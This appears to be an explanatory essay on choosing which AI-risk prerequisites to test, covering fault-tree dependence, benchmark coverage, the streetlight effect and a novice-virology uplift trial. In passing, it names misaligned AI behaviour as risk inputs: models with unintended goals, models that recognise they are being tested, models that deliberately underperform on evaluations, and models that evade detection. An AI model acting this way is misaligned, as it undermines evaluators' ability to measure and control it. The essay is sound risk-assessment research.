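Varying the probabilities changes neither the shape of the tree nor the assumption that the prerequisites are independent. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI system's capabilities to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Dependence can change P(T) a great deal. With the same four probabilities, P(T) could be as low as 0, if an unintended goal occurred only when something else the scenario needs was missing, or as high as 0.2, if it occurred only when everything else was present.

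A still comes first in all these cases. The rule for conjunctions puts A ahead of B however the prerequisites depend on one another, and a similar argument puts it ahead of C and D. Finding an unintended goal multiplies P(T) by five. A test result with probability r can raise P(T) to at most P(T) / r. Every possible result for C or D has a probability of at least 0.4, so none can multiply P(T) by more than 2.5. No result can lower P(T) further than ruling out A does.

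*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a form of dependence that is easier to miss. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on their tests will be too low at the same time. According to the paper, this possibility would probably be the most influential input in a risk model that included it. A team with many scenarios might do well to examine its testing methods before any single prerequisite.

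A missing route weakens the argument for testing A more than dependence does, because that argument relies on the scenario being impossible without A. Analysts can allow for unknown routes with a leak term, which is the probability that the harm happens in some way the tree does not show. SaferAI set this term to zero in its models for simplicity. Suppose the company sets it at 0.05, and the safeguard would block the unknown routes too. Showing that the model has no unintended goal now lowers P(T) to 0.05 instead of 0. At a threshold of 0.06, the value of testing A falls from 4.8 to 0.8, because a reassuring result now puts P(T) only 0.01 below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, where only a bad result would change the company's decision, the value rises slightly, from 8.6 to 9.0. The order of the tests stays the same, because the leak shrinks all the intervals in the same proportion.

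The order can change if the unknown route shares some of the prerequisites. Suppose the team has forgotten that a person could order the model to do harm. The model would still need direct control or trusting staff, but it would not need a goal of its own or any ability to recognise tests. If the chance that such a person exists is 0.3, refuting A leaves P(T) at 0.21, and the best prerequisite to test is the omitted one, the existence of that person. If the chance is 0.5, C and D also rank above A.

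Because analysts cannot list every way an AI system might fail, Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving a generous margin for risks that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues draw a compatible conclusion from the workshop, that many current models give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still be useful for comparing interventions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

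Asking someone else to draw the tree is an easy way to look for omissions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two people who each draw a diagram of what would change their forecast. Their most informative questions differ, and one diagram contains a question the other person had never considered. The post suggests that people put their own probabilities on each other's diagrams, which shows whether they disagree about the probabilities or about what belongs in the diagram. The safety team should get its second diagram from someone who has not seen the first.

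### The charge of false precision

Critics may say that nobody knows the probability of an unintended goal to within a factor of two, so a calculation that gives 0.0635 for A and 0.0029 for C only makes a guess look precise. Some experts at the workshop similarly doubted that detailed models are worth building while the data are so poor, because detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make the results depend heavily on weak assumptions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

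The usual reply is that a team that picks a test by instinct relies on the same guesses without stating them. Someone who wants to test A first must think that an unintended goal is neither almost certain nor already ruled out, and that the scenario depends on it. Once these beliefs are written down, a colleague can dispute them one at a time. Murray and colleagues say they publish their numbers despite the warning partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

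The reply is mostly right, but instinct doesn't always use the same guesses as the tree. SaferAI observes in its own paper that an expert who judges a large step as a whole may allow for routes that splitting the step into parts would leave out. If an experienced researcher feels that the calculated order is wrong, the team should look for a missing route before dismissing the feeling. People also tend to repeat numbers without the doubts attached to them. A figure of 0.126 that a team made up to compare four experiments could be cited a month later in an argument about whether to release the model. Even if the ranking of the experiments survives large errors, that doesn't show that the figure itself is accurate.

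Wisakanto and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using broad bands of likelihood. Bands work well for separating rare events from common ones, but if each band covered a factor of ten, all four prerequisites would fall in the same band, between 0.1 and 1, and the team could not rank them.

Reporting the ranking together with what it depends on would be more useful. The team could say that it is testing A first because every route it knows of needs A, and because it thinks A is less likely than each of the other prerequisites. That statement gives no precise probabilities, and a critic can see at once what would overturn it. A team deciding whether to spend a week on one experiment can produce such a statement in an afternoon by trying a few values for each prerequisite. SaferAI's full procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, which may be reasonable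 for a regulator setting a limit on risk.

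## Why researchers test what is easiest to measure

A team can work out that it should test A first and then test B anyway, because a benchmark for B is ready to run and a good test of A would take months to build. Jackson and colleagues think this happens throughout AI risk assessment, and describe the field's estimates as "driven by data availability rather than causal relevance". They blame a division of labour in which some people describe scenarios and others produce numbers, so nobody tells the second group which numbers the scenarios need. This is the opinion of people who build risk models, and they offer no count to support it.

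### What a count of benchmark questions shows

A partial count exists. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks and had a language model label each question with the items it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the labels agreed well with those of human experts. The count includes:

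| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Harmful pursuit of goals, or power-seeking | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
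| Automating AI research | 0 |

These benchmarks would help little in testing the company's scenario. Fifteen questions relate to A, the unintended goal. Another 813 are labeled "misalignment", but most of those come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Nothing in the list matches B closely. C and D are missing because they are facts about the company, and Prandi and colleagues counted only capabilities and propensities of models.

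The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because the six benchmarks are mostly general ones. The same paper lists tests that five leading developers use, including some from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that are not among the six. Earlier sections also described specialised tests for hidden goals and for whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. A count of questions is also a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out work such as laboratory trials that take months. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some of the most widely used benchmarks hardly touch the prerequisites of the worst scenarios.

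The benchmarks in this count test propensities far more often than capabilities, which complicates the common complaint that researchers test capabilities and neglect propensities. But they mostly cover propensities that questions with an answer key can measure, such as stating falsehoods, and no such key exists for seeking power. About 88,600 of the questions on stating falsehoods come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer counts as a falsehood.

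### What draws researchers to the easy test

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI bases its estimates on benchmarks, although it considers red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive kinds of evidence. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, while uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Both take a lot of resources, apply to one model and soon go out of date, whereas anyone can run a benchmark on many models with few resources. These reasons are sensible, but they leave the estimates based on evidence that SaferAI considers less comprehensive.

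SaferAI requires a benchmark to be relevant to the scenario, as confirmed by experts, and accepted by the research community. It judges acceptance partly by citations and by whether the benchmark appears on influential leaderboards. Wide use is some evidence of quality, but under this rule popular benchmarks qualify easily and become more popular, while even a good new test of a neglected prerequisite may fail to qualify.

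Developers also want numbers they can compare. Jackson and colleagues observe that most evaluations are designed to be reproducible and comparable across models, often under simplified conditions. A score that ranks a new model against twenty others is useful to its developer even if it provides little information about any threat.

Disagreement over definitions discourages work on dispositions in particular. Even "reliability", one of the most heavily tested propensities, has no agreed definition. Prandi and colleagues found that one benchmark measures it as consistency on hard problems and another as variation between academic subjects. Someone who tests for an unintended goal must first decide what counts as a goal and how long it has to last, and a critic who dislikes the result can reject the definition.

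Harder studies also take longer to publish. A laboratory trial described below finished on 22 August 2025, and its paper is dated 18 February 2026. We can only guess how much such delays influence what AI safety researchers choose to study, but there is better evidence about similar pressures in genetics.

### Which genes biologists study

Humans have over 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and most research concerns a small minority of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes to predict how many publications each gene had. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen of the features were enough for a correlation of 0.61. They include the gene's length and the amount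 of its product in various tissues, which affect how easily traditional laboratory methods can handle the gene. Adding the number of publications on similar genes in other species to the full set of features raised the correlation to 0.87.

A gene's importance explains some of the attention it gets. The most studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as links to human traits, but they get about 13 times as much attention. Government funding follows a similar pattern. When Stoeger and colleagues predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, their predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending, compared with 0.43 when they used only the gene's known links to disease.

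These correlations do not cleanly separate ease from importance, because four of the fifteen features measure how well people or cells tolerate changes to the gene, which is a sign of how much the gene matters. One historical pattern is harder to explain by importance. Within a family of closely related genes, the first member tends to have more publications than the second.

Researchers can still neglect something after it becomes cheap to measure. Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, so including a neglected gene costs almost nothing extra. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that neglected genes often turn up among the results of such experiments, but that scientists drop them when they summarise the results and write them up. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that genes flagged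 by genome-wide data were still getting little attention unless scientists had studied them before the pandemic. It was not yet clear how important those genes were for the disease.

A safety team could likewise collect evidence on all four prerequisites and then write mainly about the one its readers already know how to interpret.

### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a man looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, although he lost them elsewhere. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can reasonably search this way, provided that others share the benefit of what they find.

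Suppose five people each choose among the same five projects, twice. A project pays 15 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.7. After the first round everyone sees what the chosen projects paid, and any number of people can choose the same project without reducing its payoff. If nobody knows beforehand what any project will pay, the five people each try a different project in the first round and all choose the best one in the second. Each person expects 3.6 from the first round and 11.0 from the second, or 14.6 in total.

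Suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project yields 6. Choosing it in both rounds yields a certain 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first expects 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, when they can switch to the known project if the unknown one turns out worse, for a total of 11.4. Everyone therefore chooses the known project, and each ends up with 12 instead of 14.6.

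A lone explorer would lose 0.6 on average, but would give each of the other four an expected gain of 1.8. If four people explored and the fifth took the known project, the average payoff would be 15.4, higher than with no information. So the information helps a group that cooperates, but does harm when each member leaves the exploring to someone else.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who played 720 rounds of an online game in groups of five. The players searched for gems hidden behind five mountains. In some rounds the researchers showed everyone the location of a medium-value gem before the search began. Compared with rounds that started with no information, this had three effects:

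- The group's earnings fell by about 5%.
- The share of unknown mountains that the group explored fell by 38.6 percentage points.
- In rounds that contained a top-value gem, the chance of finding one fell by 56%.

Showing the players a low-value gem made no significant difference. The effect weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and it disappeared when only one could.

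The researchers then looked for the same pattern in work on 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where they had found only weak candidates. A moderate early lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Diseases with moderate leads might differ from the others in other ways, so the researchers used the fact that scientists can study some human genes cheaply in mice and tend to study those genes early, whether or not they are promising. This analysis supported the result. The paper is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

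A fairly good benchmark resembles the medium-value project. Each laboratory learns enough from it to make it worth running, and can hope that another will pay for the harder study and publish it. A useless benchmark would do less damage, because nobody would settle for it. The comparison is loose because every choice in the game cost the same. Hard safety tests usually cost more, which should make the known option even more tempting. Competition might make it less tempting if whoever runs a new kind of test first gets most of the credit. But Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first, which suggests that the reward for being first is modest.

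### A biology benchmark and a laboratory trial

Researchers have run an easy test and a hard test for a scenario in which a person with no laboratory training uses a language model to make a dangerous virus. Besides a person with the intention and the materials, the scenario requires that the model have the relevant knowledge and that this knowledge make a novice more successful in the laboratory.

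Benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measure a model's knowledge with expert-written questions and involve no laboratory work. A very low score would be good evidence against the scenario, because a model cannot pass on knowledge it does not have. A high score would not show whether a novice could use that knowledge.

Leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, so another high score would surprise few people. Suppose a team assigns a probability of 0.95 to a model having the relevant biology knowledge and 0.3 to that knowledge greatly helping novices. If the two are independent, a perfect test of the model's knowledge would remove about 2% of the variance in the team's estimate of whether both are true, while a perfect test of whether the knowledge greatly helps novices would remove about 93%.

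In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of AI assistance on novices. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

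The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Before the trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. That forecast implied about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but only four succeeded. The trial showed fairly clearly that eight weeks of access to these models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the whole sequence.

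It is still unclear whether AI somewhat increases a small chance of success. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the ratio the forecasters expected, which was 27 to 12, or 2.25. The trial is strong evidence against their forecast of how many people would succeed with AI, but it does not rule out their forecast of how much AI would multiply the chance of success.

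The cause was the low success rate in both groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

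If we treat the trial like the weak tests earlier, it had a sensitivity of 0.36 for a doubling and a false-positive rate of at most about 0.05. A result that is not statistically significant multiplies the odds of a doubling versus no effect by 0.64 / 0.95 = 0.67. Someone who thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling only from 0.5 to 0.4. The AI group did slightly worse, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than the lack of significance alone. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

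Other results point towards a modest benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

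Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The second is that the novices did not use the models as fully as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

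The trial's results also go out of date quickly. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial came much closer to measuring the harm than a benchmark can, but a regulator still could not use it to determine whether current models double a novice's chances.

### When the easy test is the right one

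The benchmark can still be worth paying for. Suppose it costs 0.1 and a trial costs 10, and the team uses the probabilities above. The ratio rule for ordering tests gives 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 for the benchmark and 10 / 0.7 = 14.3 for the trial. The benchmark has the lower ratio, so it should come first, as the cheap test of B did. But it would be a mistake to follow a high score with a second benchmark of the same knowledge.

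An easy test can also be the better choice, as when a cheap test of C had a higher net value than a weak and expensive test of A. A question is not valuable just because researchers have neglected it. Stoeger and colleagues caution that simply studying little-studied genes may not be very informative.

Tests that are easy to run have a further advantage when models change quickly. A company can run a benchmark on every release and see a trend, which it could hardly do with an eight-week trial. A company could also infer much more about its next model from a benchmark score if several trials had shown how novices' success varies with the scores of the models they use. A single trial in which everyone had access to the same models can't establish that relationship.

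Some researchers defend easy tests as a way to develop methods. SaferAI began with cyberattacks partly because they are easier to quantify, and it intends its method to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well. This order seems sensible, because a method that fails on cyberattacks, where records are comparatively plentiful, is unlikely to work on loss of control, which has no such records. But the defense holds only if researchers go on to the harder case, and it becomes less convincing if a third study in a row is still developing methods on the same benchmark. A team that uses this defense should say what the easy study will produce and which harder study will use it.

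Easy tests also help train new researchers, who probably learn more from an experiment they can finish than from one that stalls over definitions. Stoeger and colleagues found signs that working on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at greater risk, so it would be unfair to expect them to take on all the hard questions. They also cite a study which found that novelty can increase a paper's impact when combined with an established line of research. A supervisor could similarly have a student apply a familiar method to a neglected prerequisite.

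### Checks before choosing

These defences are easy to invent after a team has already picked its favourite experiment. A few checks beforehand make that harder.

Forecasts that team members write down before a test help show whether it is worth running. If everyone gives one result a probability of 0.95, the test can remove at most about a fifth as much variance as an equally important test with two equally likely results. At least one forecast should come from someone outside the project, since people who want to run an experiment may exaggerate how uncertain its result is. The team should also forecast what will happen in the comparison group. In the biology trial, the forecast rate without AI was 12%, nearly twice the actual rate, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots to estimate such rates.

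The team writes one sentence for each possible result, saying what someone would do differently. If the sentences are the same, the test may still help develop a method or train someone, but the team should then give that as its reason for running it. For a trial, each sentence should include the effect size that matters. A regulator who would restrict a model only if a quarter of novices succeeded with its help could have learned a lot from a trial of 153 people, but one who would act on a doubling of the odds needed a trial about six times as large.

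People often call a test infeasible without estimating its cost, but an estimate would let them weigh that cost against the test's value. The participants in the biology trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, counting 37 four-hour sessions each. A trial of 900 people with the same attendance would take about 133,000 hours, which may be too much for one company but acceptable for a government. In the company's case, at a threshold of 0.15, the improved test of A is a better choice than the cheap test of C if developing and running it costs less than 6.44 in total. That limit is the value of the improved test before costs minus the net value of testing C. If the team estimates the total cost at 5, the fact that C is easier to test is not a good reason to choose it.

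The team should also estimate what intermediate versions of the test would cost. Hong and colleagues got more information from the same 153 people by recording how far each had progressed, not just whether they finished. Progress is a proxy for success, but it produced usable data when too few people finished.

In the gem experiment, groups explored more when nobody had shown them a decent option at the start. A safety team can imitate that condition by ranking the prerequisites from the fault tree before searching for benchmarks. It should then report on every prerequisite in the ranking, including those it did not test.

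A team can pass all these checks and still leave the most useful experiment to someone else, because it would pay the whole cost while every laboratory shared the result. Shared funding can solve this problem. The biology trial received money from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several developers of the most advanced models. A funder can also assign different prerequisites to different teams, so that they do not all run the same benchmark.
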